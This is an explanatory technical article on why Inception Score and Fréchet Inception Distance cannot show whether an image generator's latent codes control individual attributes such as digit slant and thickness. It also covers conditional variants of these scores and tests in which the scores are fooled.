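# Why Inception Score and Fréchet Inception Distance Can Miss Attribute Control in Image Generators, and How Disentangled Factors Are Checked

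## Image generators, latent codes and the two standard scores

An image generator is a model that turns numbers into a picture. Researchers usually grade one with the Inception Score (IS), introduced in 2016, and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), introduced in 2017. Each score reduces a large batch of generated images to one number, which is meant to reflect whether the pictures look real and vary enough. People who use generators often want more specific control, such as a setting that slants a handwritten digit further to the right without changing anything else about it. Neither score takes the value of any such setting as an input, so researchers check this kind of control by other means.

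### Generators, codes and factors of variation

A generator's inputs are numbers called latent codes. Some are continuous and others are categories (one of ten, for instance), and a computer usually draws most or all of them at random. *Generative Models* (2026) describes the generator as a nonlinear map from a latent space, the set of all possible codes, to the space of the data. Each draw of the codes gives one image, and the generator's output distribution is how often different images would appear over an endless run of draws.

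Both scores grew out of work on generative adversarial networks (GANs), which *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced. A GAN pairs the generator with a second network, the discriminator, which estimates the probability that an image came from the training data. Training adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the generator to cause more of them. In the ideal case, the generator reproduces the distribution of the training data, and the discriminator outputs one half for every image. Many newer generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in small steps. IS and FID work the same way for both kinds, because all they need from a generator is its images.

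Handwritten digits are a convenient example of what codes can do. The MNIST dataset has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of digits written by US Census Bureau employees and high-school students. Each image is 28 by 28 grey pixels and is labelled with its digit, but not with the digit's slant or stroke thickness, although both are easy to see.

Digit, slant and stroke thickness are factors of variation, or properties that differ across the images in a dataset. Bengio, Courville and Vincent, in *Representation Learning* (2012), argued that a learning system should separate such factors because they tend to change independently in the world. For MNIST, Chen, Duan and colleagues, in *InfoGAN* (2016), described an ideal generator with one ten-way code for the digit and two continuous codes for its slant and thickness. Ordinary GAN training rewards realistic images regardless of how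 the generator uses its codes, so changing a single input number may alter the slant, thickness and digit all at once.

Suppose a developer wants one code to control a digit's slant, so that moving the code from 0 to 1 tips the digit by 20 degrees. The generator has attribute control over slant if this move tips the digit by about 20 degrees without changing which digit it is or how thick its strokes are. A tip of only 5 degrees is the wrong amount. If the digit tips by the full 20 degrees but its strokes also thicken, the code is affecting another attribute as well.

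Codes are disentangled when each one corresponds to one factor of variation. Disentanglement overlaps with attribute control but is not the same, since a code that tips the digit by 5 degrees and changes nothing else is disentangled even though it misses the developer's target. In *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA*, Cunningham (2026) gives the example of a face, where a change of pose should change exactly one component of the representation and leave the components for eye colour and hair length unchanged. Cunningham notes that there is no universal notion of disentanglement and uses a statistical definition, which requires the codes that a network assigns to the data to be independent of one another. *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) surveys other definitions, which require that a change in one code affect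 only one factor and that a change in one factor affect only one code. These definitions are closest to what a person adjusting a code cares about.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a code has ten equally likely values. If the value can always be identified from the image, the mutual information between code and image is ln 10, or about 2.30 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If the image contains no information about the value, it is 0.

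### Inception Score

Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, proposed IS as an alternative to human judges. GAN training gives no objective measure for comparing two models, so they had been paying annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to tell generated images from real ones. The results depended on the task setup and the annotators' motivation. They also changed drastically when annotators learned of their mistakes, because the annotators then got better at spotting flaws and judged the same kind of image more harshly.

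The automatic method starts with Inception, a neural network that classifies photographs into the 1,000 categories of a dataset called ImageNet. For each generated image x, Inception outputs a probability for every category y. Call this list p(y|x). An image with one clear object in it should give a list with nearly all the weight on one category. Averaging the lists over the whole batch gives p(y), the overall share of each category, and a generator with varied output should give an average list that spreads widely. The next step compares each image's own list with the average list by means of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

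KL = sum over all y of p(y|x) × ln( p(y|x) / p(y) )

The divergence is 0 when the two lists agree exactly, and it grows as they move apart. The score is the exponential of its average over the batch:

IS = exp( average over all x of KL )

Salimans and colleagues took the exponential only because it makes the values easier to compare.

Take a batch in which ten classes are equally frequent and the classifier recognises every image with certainty, as a good digit classifier might do with clean MNIST digits. An image of a 3 has probability 1 on "3" and 0 on everything else, while the average list has 0.1 for each digit. The terms with probability 0 count as 0, which leaves 1 × ln(1 / 0.1) = ln 10, or about 2.30. Every other image gives the same value, so the average is also 2.30, and the exponential of ln 10 is 10. (The average KL divergence always equals the mutual information between an image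 and the label that the classifier gives it, which is why 2.30 turns up again. The generator's codes play no part in it.)

The score behaves roughly like a count of the classes that the batch covers clearly, as some variations on the ten-class case show:

| Classifier's output for the batch | Average KL | IS |
|---|---|---|
| Certain about every image, ten classes equally frequent | 2.30 | 10 |
| 90% on one class and the rest shared equally among the other nine, ten classes equally frequent | 1.76 | 5.8 |
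| Split evenly between two classes for every image, five such pairs equally frequent | 1.61 | 5 |
| Certain about every image, all in the same class | 0 | 1 |
| Spread evenly over all ten classes for every image | 0 | 1 |

A drop in certainty to 90% cuts the score by almost half. The last two rows both get the lowest possible score, one because the images are all alike and the other because none of them is recognisable. IS cannot exceed the number of categories, which is 1,000 for Inception. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017), by Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, showed that it also cannot exceed the number of images in the batch, so five images cannot score above 5, however varied the generator is. Salimans and colleagues advised using a large sample, such as 50,000 images, because the score partly measures diversity.

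Salimans and colleagues also compared the score with human raters, using CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Raters who saw an equal mix of real photographs and images from the best generator sorted 78.7% of them correctly (guessing would give 50%). When the researchers kept only the 1% of samples with the highest Inception Score, accuracy fell to 71.4%, so the images that scored well were somewhat harder to tell from photographs. This is modest support for the score, because it comes from one dataset and the researchers doubted that their raters were familiar enough with the images or motivated enough. The researchers themselves could sort more than 95% correctly.

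Salimans and colleagues also found that IS ranked whole models in the same order as their own judgment of the images. Using 50,000 images for each score, they reported an IS of 11.24 for real CIFAR-10 photographs, 8.09 for their best generator, and 3.87 for the weakest variant, from which they had removed the technique that lets the discriminator compare images within a batch. The real photographs score above 10, although CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, because the calculation uses Inception's thousand labels instead of the dataset's ten.

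### Fréchet Inception Distance

The formula for IS uses no real images. In a 2017 paper, Heusel and colleagues described this as its main drawback and introduced FID to remedy it. FID is based on the fact that two distributions are the same if the averages of a rich enough family of functions agree for both. Heusel and colleagues built these functions from Inception's internal activations, which capture more of what matters to vision than raw pixels do. For practical reasons, they compared only the mean and the covariance of these activations.

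The calculation has four steps.

1. Pass every real training image through Inception-v3 and keep the numbers at its last pooling layer, just before the network turns them into category probabilities. These are the image's Inception features, and there are 2,048 of them.
2. Compute the mean of each feature over all the real images, and the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of every feature and a measure of how each pair of features rises and falls together.
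3. Generate 50,000 images and compute the same two things for them.
4. Put both means and both covariance matrices into the formula below.

FID = ‖m − w‖² + Tr( C + W − 2(CW)^½ )

Here m and C are the mean and covariance for the generated images, and w and W are those for the real ones. The term ‖m − w‖² is the squared distance between the two means. Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the power ½ is a matrix square root. The formula gives the squared Fréchet distance between two Gaussians, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve. Heusel and colleagues chose the Gaussian because it has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, and so adds the fewest assumptions. FID is 0 when the means and covariances agree, and lower is better.

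With one feature instead of 2,048, each covariance matrix becomes a single variance, and the formula reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. Suppose the real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on this feature, and the generated images have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.8. The means contribute 0.5² = 0.25. The variances are 1 and 0.64, so the trace term is 1 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.04, which equals (1 − 0.8)². The FID is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29.

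*Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes FID between Gaussians as the squared 2-Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average squared distance that the points of one cloud must move to turn it into the other. In the example, multiplying each real value by 0.8 and adding 0.5 turns the real values into the generated ones with the smallest average squared distance. A value x then moves by 0.5 − 0.2x, and the average square of that move is again 0.29.

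With two or more features, the FID also depends on their covariance. Suppose two features each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both the real and the generated images. If they are uncorrelated in the real images but have a correlation of 0.6 in the generated ones, the FID is about 0.21, even though neither feature differs on its own. To get a low FID, a generator therefore has to reproduce how features vary together across a batch as well as how each one varies. With 2,048 features, the FID compares about 2.1 million distinct variances and covariances, plus 2,048 means.

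To show that FID improved on IS, Heusel and colleagues applied increasing levels of noise, blur and other disturbances to photographs of celebrity faces and computed both scores at each level. FID rose steadily with the damage, while IS fluctuated, stayed flat or, in the worst case, moved in the wrong direction. A standard GAN design trained on those faces reached a best FID of 21.4 with ordinary training and 12.5 with their new training method.

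### How both became standard

Researchers use these scores in large part because they are fast. Heusel and colleagues computed FID after every 1,000 training updates, and their best model of that design on the celebrity faces needed 225,000 updates. At 50,000 images per measurement, that is more than eleven million images for one training run, and they repeated each run eight times. Human raters could not evaluate a model that often during training. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) notes that, in research generally, automatic scores give a baseline that others can reproduce, while large human studies are often impractical.

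Reproducing a score also depends on calculating it the same way. An FID computed from a limited sample differs systematically from the value an unlimited sample would give, and the gap shrinks as the sample grows, so two FIDs are comparable only at the same sample size. The convention became 50,000 images, the number in both original papers. *Elucidating Representation Degradation Problem in Diffusion Model Training* (2026), for example, reports both FID and IS on 50,000 samples and uses the same reference images as an earlier, widely copied evaluation.

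Once a field has such a convention, researchers have to report the same measures for a new model to compare it with earlier ones. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 37 recent papers and found that many relied solely on automatic measures such as FID, or described their human evaluations too poorly for anyone to repeat them. Chen, Li and colleagues still call FID a standard tool in October 2026. Its use extends well beyond photographs of objects. *Brain-Gen* (2025) applies both scores to pictures that a model reconstructs from recordings of brain activity, and *Holographic generative flows with AdS/CFT* (2026) applies FID to MNIST, comparing 10,000 generated digits with 10,000 real ones. However, FID scores for digits and faces can't be compared with each other, because each measures the distance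 to a different set of real images.

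## Why a score of the whole output cannot show what each code does

IS and FID use a generator's images but not the codes that produced them. Two generators that produce the same images with the same probabilities therefore get the same IS and FID, even if one has a code for stroke thickness and the other does not.

### Equal output gives equal scores

Some quantities depend on a single image, such as its probability of being a 3 or the value of one Inception feature. The proof uses the fact that the average of any such quantity over a generator's images depends only on how often each image appears.

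IS and FID are both computed from averages over a generator's output. For IS, the average class probabilities give p(y), and the average KL divergence from p(y) gives the score. FID uses the means and covariances of image features, and the covariance of two features follows from their means and the average of their product. If two generators have the same output distribution, these averages are equal, so both generators get the same IS and FID.

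Scores are computed from finite batches, which adds sampling noise. Any particular batch of 50,000 images is equally likely to come from either of these generators, so they have the same expected score, small-sample bias and spread from run to run. Their measured FIDs will differ slightly, but only in the way that two measurements of a single generator do. *The FID Lottery* (2026) calls this variation for a fixed model the "generation lottery" and measures it by sampling one trained model repeatedly.

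The same proof applies to every score computed from the images alone, even one that compares complete distributions, so better features or larger batches would not help. Good scores and well-arranged codes may still tend to occur together in practice, since a training method might improve both.

### A code that the generator ignores

Suppose two digit generators each have a ten-way code c and a block of random noise codes. In one, c picks the digit, while in the other, some of the noise picks the digit and c has no effect. If both draw the ten digits equally often and in the same range of handwriting, their IS and FID are the same. The mutual information between c and the image is 2.30 nats for the generator that uses c and 0 for the other.

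Ordinary GAN training allows a generator to produce the same distribution of images for every value of a code, as Chen and colleagues pointed out. They tested this on MNIST by training an extra network to guess a ten-way code from the image, which gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the two. When they added a reward for that information to the training, the bound quickly reached its maximum of about 2.30. An ordinary GAN ended up with little mutual information, though they noted that a different network design might have given more.

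### Codes that the generator mixes

A generator can also use all of its codes but spread each attribute over several of them. Suppose a transformation R mixes the codes z without changing their joint distribution. A generator that applies R to z and then works exactly like the original has the same output distribution, because R(z) has the same distribution as z.

Samples of two independent standard normal codes form a round cloud, which keeps its shape when rotated. Many generators take independent normal codes, so a fixed rotation placed in front of a trained generator can mix its codes with no retraining and no change in IS or FID. This is the usual example of what the scores miss. *Where and What?* (Zhu, Xu and Tao, 2021) describes it for a model of simple rendered rooms in which one code sets the wall colour and another the floor colour. After a rotation, the codes are still independent,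 but changing either one changes both colours.

In *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022) proved a general version for generators that give every code its own image and can all make the same set of images. Each code of one generator then has a matching code in the other that gives the same image. The two output distributions agree if and only if this matching turns one generator's code distribution into the other's.

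For example, let T be stroke thickness and A be slant, both measured in standard deviations from the average, and let c1 and c2 be independent standard normal codes.

Generator 1: T = c1, A = c2

Generator 2: T = (c1 + c2)/√2, A = (c1 − c2)/√2

In generator 2, thickness and slant each have variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and because they are jointly normal, they are independent. Thickness and slant therefore have the same joint distribution in both generators. If everything else about the digits is also the same, so is the whole output distribution. Generator 2 can then make every image that generator 1 can. For example, codes of (1, 0) in generator 1 give a digit one standard deviation thicker than average with an average slant, and generator 2 makes the same digit from codes of about (0.71, 0.71).

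A person using the two generators would notice the difference. Raising c1 from 0 to 1 in generator 1 thickens the strokes by one standard deviation without changing the slant. In generator 2, the same change increases both stroke thickness and slant by 0.71 standard deviations. Raising c2 in generator 2 also thickens the strokes but reduces the slant.

Mutual information measures this. An exact reading of a continuous quantity would carry infinite information, so suppose someone measures thickness with a random error of variance 0.1. The measured thickness then has variance 1.1. For normal variables, the mutual information is half the natural logarithm of the ratio of the total variance to the variance that remains once the code is known.

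- In generator 1, knowing c1 leaves only the measurement error, which gives ½ ln(1.1/0.1), or about 1.20 nats. Knowing c2 gives 0.
- In generator 2, knowing c1 leaves a variance of 0.5 from c2 plus the error of 0.1, which gives ½ ln(1.1/0.6), or about 0.30 nats. Knowing c2 gives 0.30 as well.

Together, the two codes of generator 2 carry 1.20 nats about thickness, more than the sum of what each carries alone. The pair contains all the information about thickness, but neither code works as a thickness control by itself.

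Generator 2 belongs to a family with T = c1 cos θ + c2 sin θ and A = c1 sin θ − c2 cos θ. The angle θ sets the degree of mixing, and every member of the family has the same IS and the same FID:

| Mixing angle θ | Nats in c1 about thickness | Nats in c2 about thickness |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.20 | 0 |
| 10° | 1.07 | 0.01 |
| 30° | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| 45° (generator 2) | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Categorical codes can be mixed even more thoroughly. Suppose c and s are independent codes, each uniform over the integers 0 to 9, and the generator draws the last digit of c + s. All ten digits still appear equally often. Changing c while s stays fixed always changes the digit. The two codes together determine which digit appears, but neither gives any information about it alone.

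### The impossibility theorem

The same ambiguity affects training. A method that learns only from unlabelled images has no direct evidence about which codes stand behind them. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, turned this into a theorem. Suppose there are at least two codes, that they are independent, and that their distribution has a density (which covers continuous codes such as normal or uniform ones). Then there are infinitely many one-to-one transformations f of the code space with two properties:

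- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z.
- Almost everywhere, every component of f(z) changes when any single component of z changes.

The proof constructs f in three steps. First, f uses each code's cumulative distribution to convert the code into a uniform number between 0 and 1, then converts that number into a standard normal value. Next, it multiplies the list of these values by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) with no zero entries, which mixes all the codes but keeps the values independent standard normals. Finally, it reverses the two conversions.

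Converting to normal values matters when rotating the codes directly would change their distribution. Two uniform codes fill a square, for example, and a direct rotation would tilt it. The proof's method instead converts codes of (0.9, 0.5) to normal values of about (1.28, 0), applies generator 2's mixing to get about (0.91, 0.91), and converts these back to uniform codes of about (0.82, 0.82). Codes mixed this way still fill the original square evenly.

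Suppose a training method finds a representation in which each component matches one component of z. The data could equally well have come from a model with codes f(z), and for that model the same representation is completely entangled. Both models give the same distribution of images, so we can't tell from the images which one is right. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that this remains true with infinite data.

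The theorem and the argument about scores both depend on a transformation that leaves the output distribution unchanged. The argument about scores assumes nothing about the codes, and a researcher can get around the limit it describes by recording a finished generator's codes and comparing them with its images. The theorem concerns learning from images without codes. Locatello and colleagues proved it only for independent codes, although they expected a similar result for dependent ones.

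The theorem also covers arbitrary data, but real images may have structure that favours one arrangement of codes. A method can succeed if its built-in preferences suit that structure. Locatello and colleagues concluded that researchers should state these preferences, and trained more than 12,000 models to test existing methods.

Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) proposed one such structure in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*. They require that small changes in different factors push the image in perpendicular directions, and they add a technical condition on how these directions vary. For independent factors, at most one of them normally distributed, they proved that the images determine the factors up to their order and a one-to-one transformation of each factor separately. They proved a similar result for dependent factors if every combination of factor values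 can occur. The worked example shows why the result for independent factors allows at most one normal factor. Thickness and slant are both normal in it, so a rotation can preserve both their independence and the perpendicular directions, and generators 1 and 2 cannot be told apart from their images.

Simon and colleagues also trained 720 normalizing flows, invertible generators that can calculate the exact probability of each data point. Some were trained with a penalty that favoured perpendicular effects. All of the flows matched the true data distribution about equally well, as measured by the KL divergence between complete distributions, a stricter comparison than FID. The flows without the penalty consistently failed to recover the factors, while those with it often came close to perfect recovery. The data were synthetic and met the theory's assumptions by design, so the result is weak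 evidence about photographs, but it shows that a near-perfect output distribution is no sign of well-arranged codes.

### Attributes with the wrong spread

A separate weakness concerns the images themselves. Even when a generator's output distribution is wrong, IS and FID may fail to register the error.

IS depends only on the class probabilities that a classifier assigns to the images. A generator could draw one fixed image of each digit, all ten at the same slant and thickness, and repeat each 5,000 times. If the classifier recognises every image with certainty, this batch still gets the top score of 10. *TinyGAN* (2020) makes the same point about a model that produces a single image per class, and notes that such a model cannot get a good FID.

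FID does better because it compares the spread of features with that of real images. Suppose one feature equals a digit's thickness, measured in standard deviations. If thickness varies half as much in the generated digits as in real ones, this feature adds (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25 to the FID, and if the generated digits all have the same thickness, it adds 1. The effect shrinks when the feature responds only weakly to thickness, and it disappears when no feature responds. Inception learned to classify photographs, which does not necessarily require an object's precise geometry. For this reason, DeVries, Romero and colleagues (2019) decided against using Inception to encode object positions in *On the Evaluation of Conditional GANs*.

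FID can also miss an error in thickness even when a feature responds to thickness, because FID compares only means and covariances. Suppose half of the generated digits are one standard deviation thinner than average and the other half are one standard deviation thicker. The mean is still 0 and the standard deviation is still 1, so the thickness feature adds nothing to FID, although no digit has strokes of average thickness. Other features that respond to thickness differently might still reveal the error.

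FID can also rise when attributes vary together in the wrong way, for example when thick digits lean to the right more often than in the real data. Mixed codes are a different fault, though the two are easy to confuse. Thickness and slant are uncorrelated across generator 2's output, and its only fault is how its codes relate to its images.

Richer features and finer comparisons of distributions could reduce all of these errors. Neither would help with an ignored or mixed code.

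### Scores within each condition

A score can detect ignored and mixed codes if it uses each image together with its condition, meaning the label or code value that produced it. One way is to group the generated images by condition and the real images by label, compute an FID for each group, and average the results. Researchers call this intra-FID or within-class FID. *On the Dangers of Bootstrapping Generation for Continual Learning and Beyond* (2025) averages over class labels in this way.

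In *Evaluation Metrics for Conditional Image Generation*, Benny, Galanti and colleagues (2020) added a between-class FID, which compares the average features of the generated classes with those of the real classes. They proved that the plain FID is at most the sum of the within-class and between-class values, so a generator can have a low FID and still do badly on either of them.

For IS, they proved an exact equation: IS is the between-class score multiplied by the within-class score. The between-class score measures how much the requested class tells about the class that the classifier recognises, and it should be high. The within-class score measures how much the recognised class varies among images with the same request, and it should be close to 1. With ten clearly drawn and equally frequent digits, the IS of 10 can split in very different ways:

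| How the generator responds to the ten-way code | Between-class score | Within-class score | IS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always draws the requested digit | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Draws the requested digit half of the time and a random digit otherwise | 1.87 | 5.35 | 10 |
| Ignores the code | 1 | 10 | 10 |

DeVries and colleagues proposed the Fréchet Joint Distance (FJD). They turn each condition into a list of numbers, multiply the list by a weight α, attach it to the image's Inception features, and apply the FID formula to the combined lists. A digit label, for example, becomes ten numbers, with a 1 in the position for that digit and 0s elsewhere. The covariance matrices then include how image features and conditions vary together, so a generator that ignores its condition gets a worse score. With α = 0, the FJD is the same as the FID. DeVries and colleagues recommend choosing α so that, in the real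 data, the image vectors and the weighted condition vectors have the same average length.

Both methods work on the thickness example. Suppose that every real digit has an exact thickness label, that the image features are simply thickness and slant, and that c1 is meant to set thickness. A third generator ignores c1 and takes thickness from a spare code instead. With α = 1, the distances are:

| Generator | FID | FID within each requested thickness, averaged | FJD |
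|---|---|---|---|
| Generator 1 (c1 sets thickness) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Generator 2 (c1 and c2 mixed) | 0 | 1.17 | 0.40 |
| Third generator (c1 ignored) | 0 | 2.00 | 1.17 |

The 1.17 for generator 2 comes from comparing its digits with real ones at each requested thickness t. Real digits with that label have thickness t and a slant that averages 0. Generator 2's digits average 0.71t in both thickness and slant, and their spread is also wrong. The distance between the two is 0.59 × (1 + t²), which averages to 1.17 over all requests.

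### What these versions need and still miss

These scores require real images labeled with the attribute being checked, and each code needs a matching label. MNIST labels the digit, so the scores can check a digit code. It does not label slant or thickness, so someone would first have to measure those on the real images.

When a generator learns its categories without labels, as InfoGAN does, nobody knows in advance which code value stands for which digit. Benny and colleagues suggest classifying the generated images, then choosing the one-to-one match between code values and digits that best fits the classifier's predictions.

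The scores also need enough images for each condition. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, far too few to estimate the covariance of 2,048 features. Benny and colleagues found the within-class FID very unstable with so few images, so they computed it on 50 randomly chosen features at a time and averaged 100 runs.

The difficulty grows with continuous attributes, since two images may never share exactly the same value. Benny and colleagues left this case open, along with text prompts. *Continuous Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks (cGAN) with Generator Regularization* (2021) averages the FID over 899 rotation angles of rendered chairs, with 200 generated images at each angle. This is possible because the rendering software provides the exact angle of every real image. For text, *Evaluating Text-to-Image and Text-to-Video Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance*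 (2025) uses a version of the FID that takes the prompt into account, since the plain FID may fail to penalise realistic images unrelated to the prompt.

Even with good labels, a conditional score covers only the attributes that the labels describe. By the same invariance argument, if two generators produce the same distribution of images for every digit label, their within-class FID and FJD are equal, even if only one of them mixes the codes for slant and thickness. DeVries and colleagues saw a similar effect when they swapped the conditions of pairs of simple drawn shapes that differed only in scale, orientation or position. The FJD stayed constant when the condition was a shape label, because the swapped images had the same shape, but it changed when the condition was an outline or a box around the object.

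A joint score also combines several qualities in one number. DeVries and colleagues tested this by scaling the random noise in BigGAN, a generator of ImageNet photographs. Less noise gives images that match the requested class more often but vary less. A classifier recognised the requested class in 81.7% of images at a noise scale of 0.25, against 27.0% at a scale of 2. FID was better at the smaller scale, at 22.6 against 31.9. FJD was slightly better at the larger scale, at 49.1 against 50.5, even though far fewer of those images matched the request, because FJD also gets worse when images within a class lack variety. The balance depends on α, so FJD values are comparable only between evaluations that use the same α, the same encoding of the conditions and the same real images. *Art Creation with Multi-Conditional StyleGANs* (2022) calls the difficulty of comparing models with different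 conditions the main drawback of FJD.

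## What controlled tests show the two scores do and do not detect

In a controlled test, a researcher changes a set of images by a known amount and recomputes the score. This can show whether IS and FID respond to changes in the images, but not what a generator's codes do. Some researchers alter the images, while others alter only the Inception features, without producing any images.

### Damaged photographs and early criticism of Inception Score

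In the original FID paper, Heusel and colleagues tested the score by disturbing a set of face pictures in six ways. They added Gaussian noise, blur, black rectangles, a swirl or salt-and-pepper noise, or mixed in a growing share of ImageNet pictures. These tests were sensible for a score of realism, but the first five disturbances damage the face and the sixth replaces it. None of them turns one acceptable face into another, as a change of hair colour would.

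*A Note on the Inception Score* (Barratt and Sharma, 2018) describes five shortcomings of IS, the first two in the score itself and the other three in how people used it.

1. IS depends on small details of the classifier. Three versions of Inception label ImageNet photographs almost equally well, with accuracies between 75.6% and 77.7%. They gave the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs scores of 9.74, 10.85 and 11.24.
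2. Researchers usually split the images into ten groups and average the ten scores. The number of groups changes the result, from 9.91 with one group to 9.81 with twenty. Groups of 5,000 images are also too small for a good estimate of how often each of 1,000 categories appears.
3. IS gives misleading results for images unlike those in ImageNet. Barratt and Sharma measured how uncertain Inception's category probabilities are, in bits. The average was 1.97 for ImageNet photographs, 4.66 for CIFAR-10 photographs and 6.51 for random pixels, so CIFAR-10 came out closer to random pixels than to ImageNet. Inception's ten most common labels for CIFAR-10 included "milk can" and "threshing machine".
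4. Choosing models by their IS rewards images that exploit the classifier. Barratt and Sharma started from random pixels and adjusted each image until Inception was sure of one category, working through all 1,000 categories in turn. The images scored 986, close to the maximum of 1,000, at a time when the best published scores were around 10. Applied to the output of a GAN, the same method gave about 900, and the images looked no more natural than before.
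5. A generator that replays its training images would score extremely well, so a high IS needs a separate check for copying.

The third point matters most for attributes, because IS detects a new slant or hairstyle only if it changes the predicted probabilities of ImageNet's categories. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2018) found a related failure in *An Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics of Generative Adversarial Networks*. When they removed whole clusters of similar images from a set, IS and a close variant hardly changed, while every other score they tested responded. They suspected that a mismatch between their dataset and ImageNet's classes caused this.

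### Images made to get a good score

FID can be manipulated in the same kind of way as IS. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, changed the pixel values of ImageNet photographs by no more than 0.01 and raised the FID between the originals and the altered copies to about 7,900. They also produced a set of random-noise images with an FID of only 1.05 from ImageNet.

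Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, started with 512 noise images of 64 by 64 pixels and adjusted only their pixels, by gradient descent, until the mean and covariance of their Inception features were close to those of a reference set of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for a separate set of 512 real ImageNet photographs. Repeating the procedure with CIFAR-10 gave 31.1 for the noise images and 76.0 for real photographs.

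Real photographs score as badly as 58.6 because the sets are so small. With only 512 images, the estimated covariances of 2,048 features contain a lot of chance variation, which differs between two sets of real photographs. The optimised images copy the chance variation of the same reference set used to score them. The result shows that unrecognisable images can get a good FID, but because of this dependence on the reference set, which Chen points out, the gap between 24.7 and 58.6 doesn't measure how often an ordinary generator would beat real photographs.

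Training a generator to lower FID can improve the score without improving the images. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) describes training that directly reduces the Fréchet distance between generated and real features. When the training used Inception features alone, FID improved greatly, but measurements with newer feature networks still showed gaps in quality. In a stress test with a learning rate 100 times larger, Inception-based scores reached extreme values, but the images looked no better.

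### Kernel Inception Distance

Chen also tested the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018), in *Demystifying MMD GANs*, proposed as an improved measure of GAN training. KID uses the same Inception features as FID but does not fit a Gaussian to them. It starts with a formula for the similarity of two images, called a kernel:

k(x, y) = ( x·y / d + 1 )³

Here x and y are the feature lists of the two images, x·y is the sum of the products of matching features, and d is the number of features, 2,048. KID combines three averages of this similarity:

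KID = (average over pairs of real images) + (average over pairs of generated images) − 2 × (average over pairs with one of each)

If both sets come from the same distribution, the expected KID estimate is 0 at any sample size, so KID lacks FID's systematic small-sample error. A single estimate can still be slightly negative.

With one feature, multiplying out the cube gives

KID = 3 × (difference in the average of x)² + 3 × (difference in the average of x²)² + (difference in the average of x³)²

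The first two terms compare the mean and the variance, as FID does. The third responds when one distribution is more lopsided than the other, and nothing in the formula responds to differences beyond that. For the batch of half thin and half thick digits that FID misses, the averages of x, x² and x³ are 0, 1 and 0, the same as for a normal distribution of thickness, so KID is 0 too. Borji (2021), in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*, describes the same limit for both scores.

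### Changes made to the features

Chen then measured how well FID and KID rank faults by severity. Chen took Inception features from real CIFAR-10 photographs, compressed to 128 numbers per image, and drew two batches of 200. One batch served as the reference, and Chen altered the other in one of eight ways. Each kind of alteration had 100 pairs of a mild and a strong version, and a score ordered a pair correctly if it was at least as high for the strong version. The last column of the table gives the results for ZID, which Chen designed to cover more kinds of fault. ZID combines six statistics on how similar the images within each batch are to one another.

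| Change to the features | FID | KID | ZID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shifts (location) | 98% | 100% | 99% |
| Spread shrinks towards the average (diversity collapse) | 27% | 64% | 100% |
| Features become linearly dependent | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Features become dependent in a nonlinear way | 45% | 61% | 92% |
| Distribution becomes lopsided (skewness) | 50% | 61% | 100% |
| Frequency of extreme values changes (kurtosis) | 52% | 48% | 100% |
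| Features split into separate clumps | 55% | 59% | 83% |
| Noise appears where real features barely vary | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Guessing on 100 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%. FID falls in this range for nonlinear dependence, skewness, kurtosis and clumps, because these changes preserve the batch's mean and covariance. KID does little better.

More images would not solve this problem. In another test, Chen used features that form two clumps but have the same mean and covariance as real CIFAR-10 features. With 2,000 images, their FID was 24.5, compared with 24.3 for a second batch of real features. With 25,000 images, the two values were 2.00 and 1.99.

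The 27% for diversity collapse is worse than guessing, and it has a different cause. Suppose the generated features have the right distribution, and someone multiplies their distance from the average by a number c. Their covariance matrix changes from C to c²C, and the trace term of FID becomes

Tr W + c² Tr C − 2c Tr (CW)^½

This is smallest when c equals Tr (CW)^½ divided by Tr C. With unlimited images, C and W are equal and the minimum is at c = 1. In small batches, C and W differ by chance, which tends to push the ratio below 1, so a slightly collapsed batch can get a better FID than one with the correct spread. Chen measured this with all 2,048 features and 2,500 images per batch. FID was 19.50 with the correct spread and 19.43 at c = 0.9. It was nearly the same at c = 0.8 as at c = 1.1, although the first batch varies too little and the second too much.

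Stronger collapse in larger batches does raise FID. Chen made the faces generated by StyleGAN2-ADA more alike by pulling the model's codes towards their average. With 5,000 images, FID was 5.97 for two batches with unaltered codes, and rose to 6.97, 22.13 and 57.89 as the codes were pulled closer to the average. KID ranked these settings in the same order.

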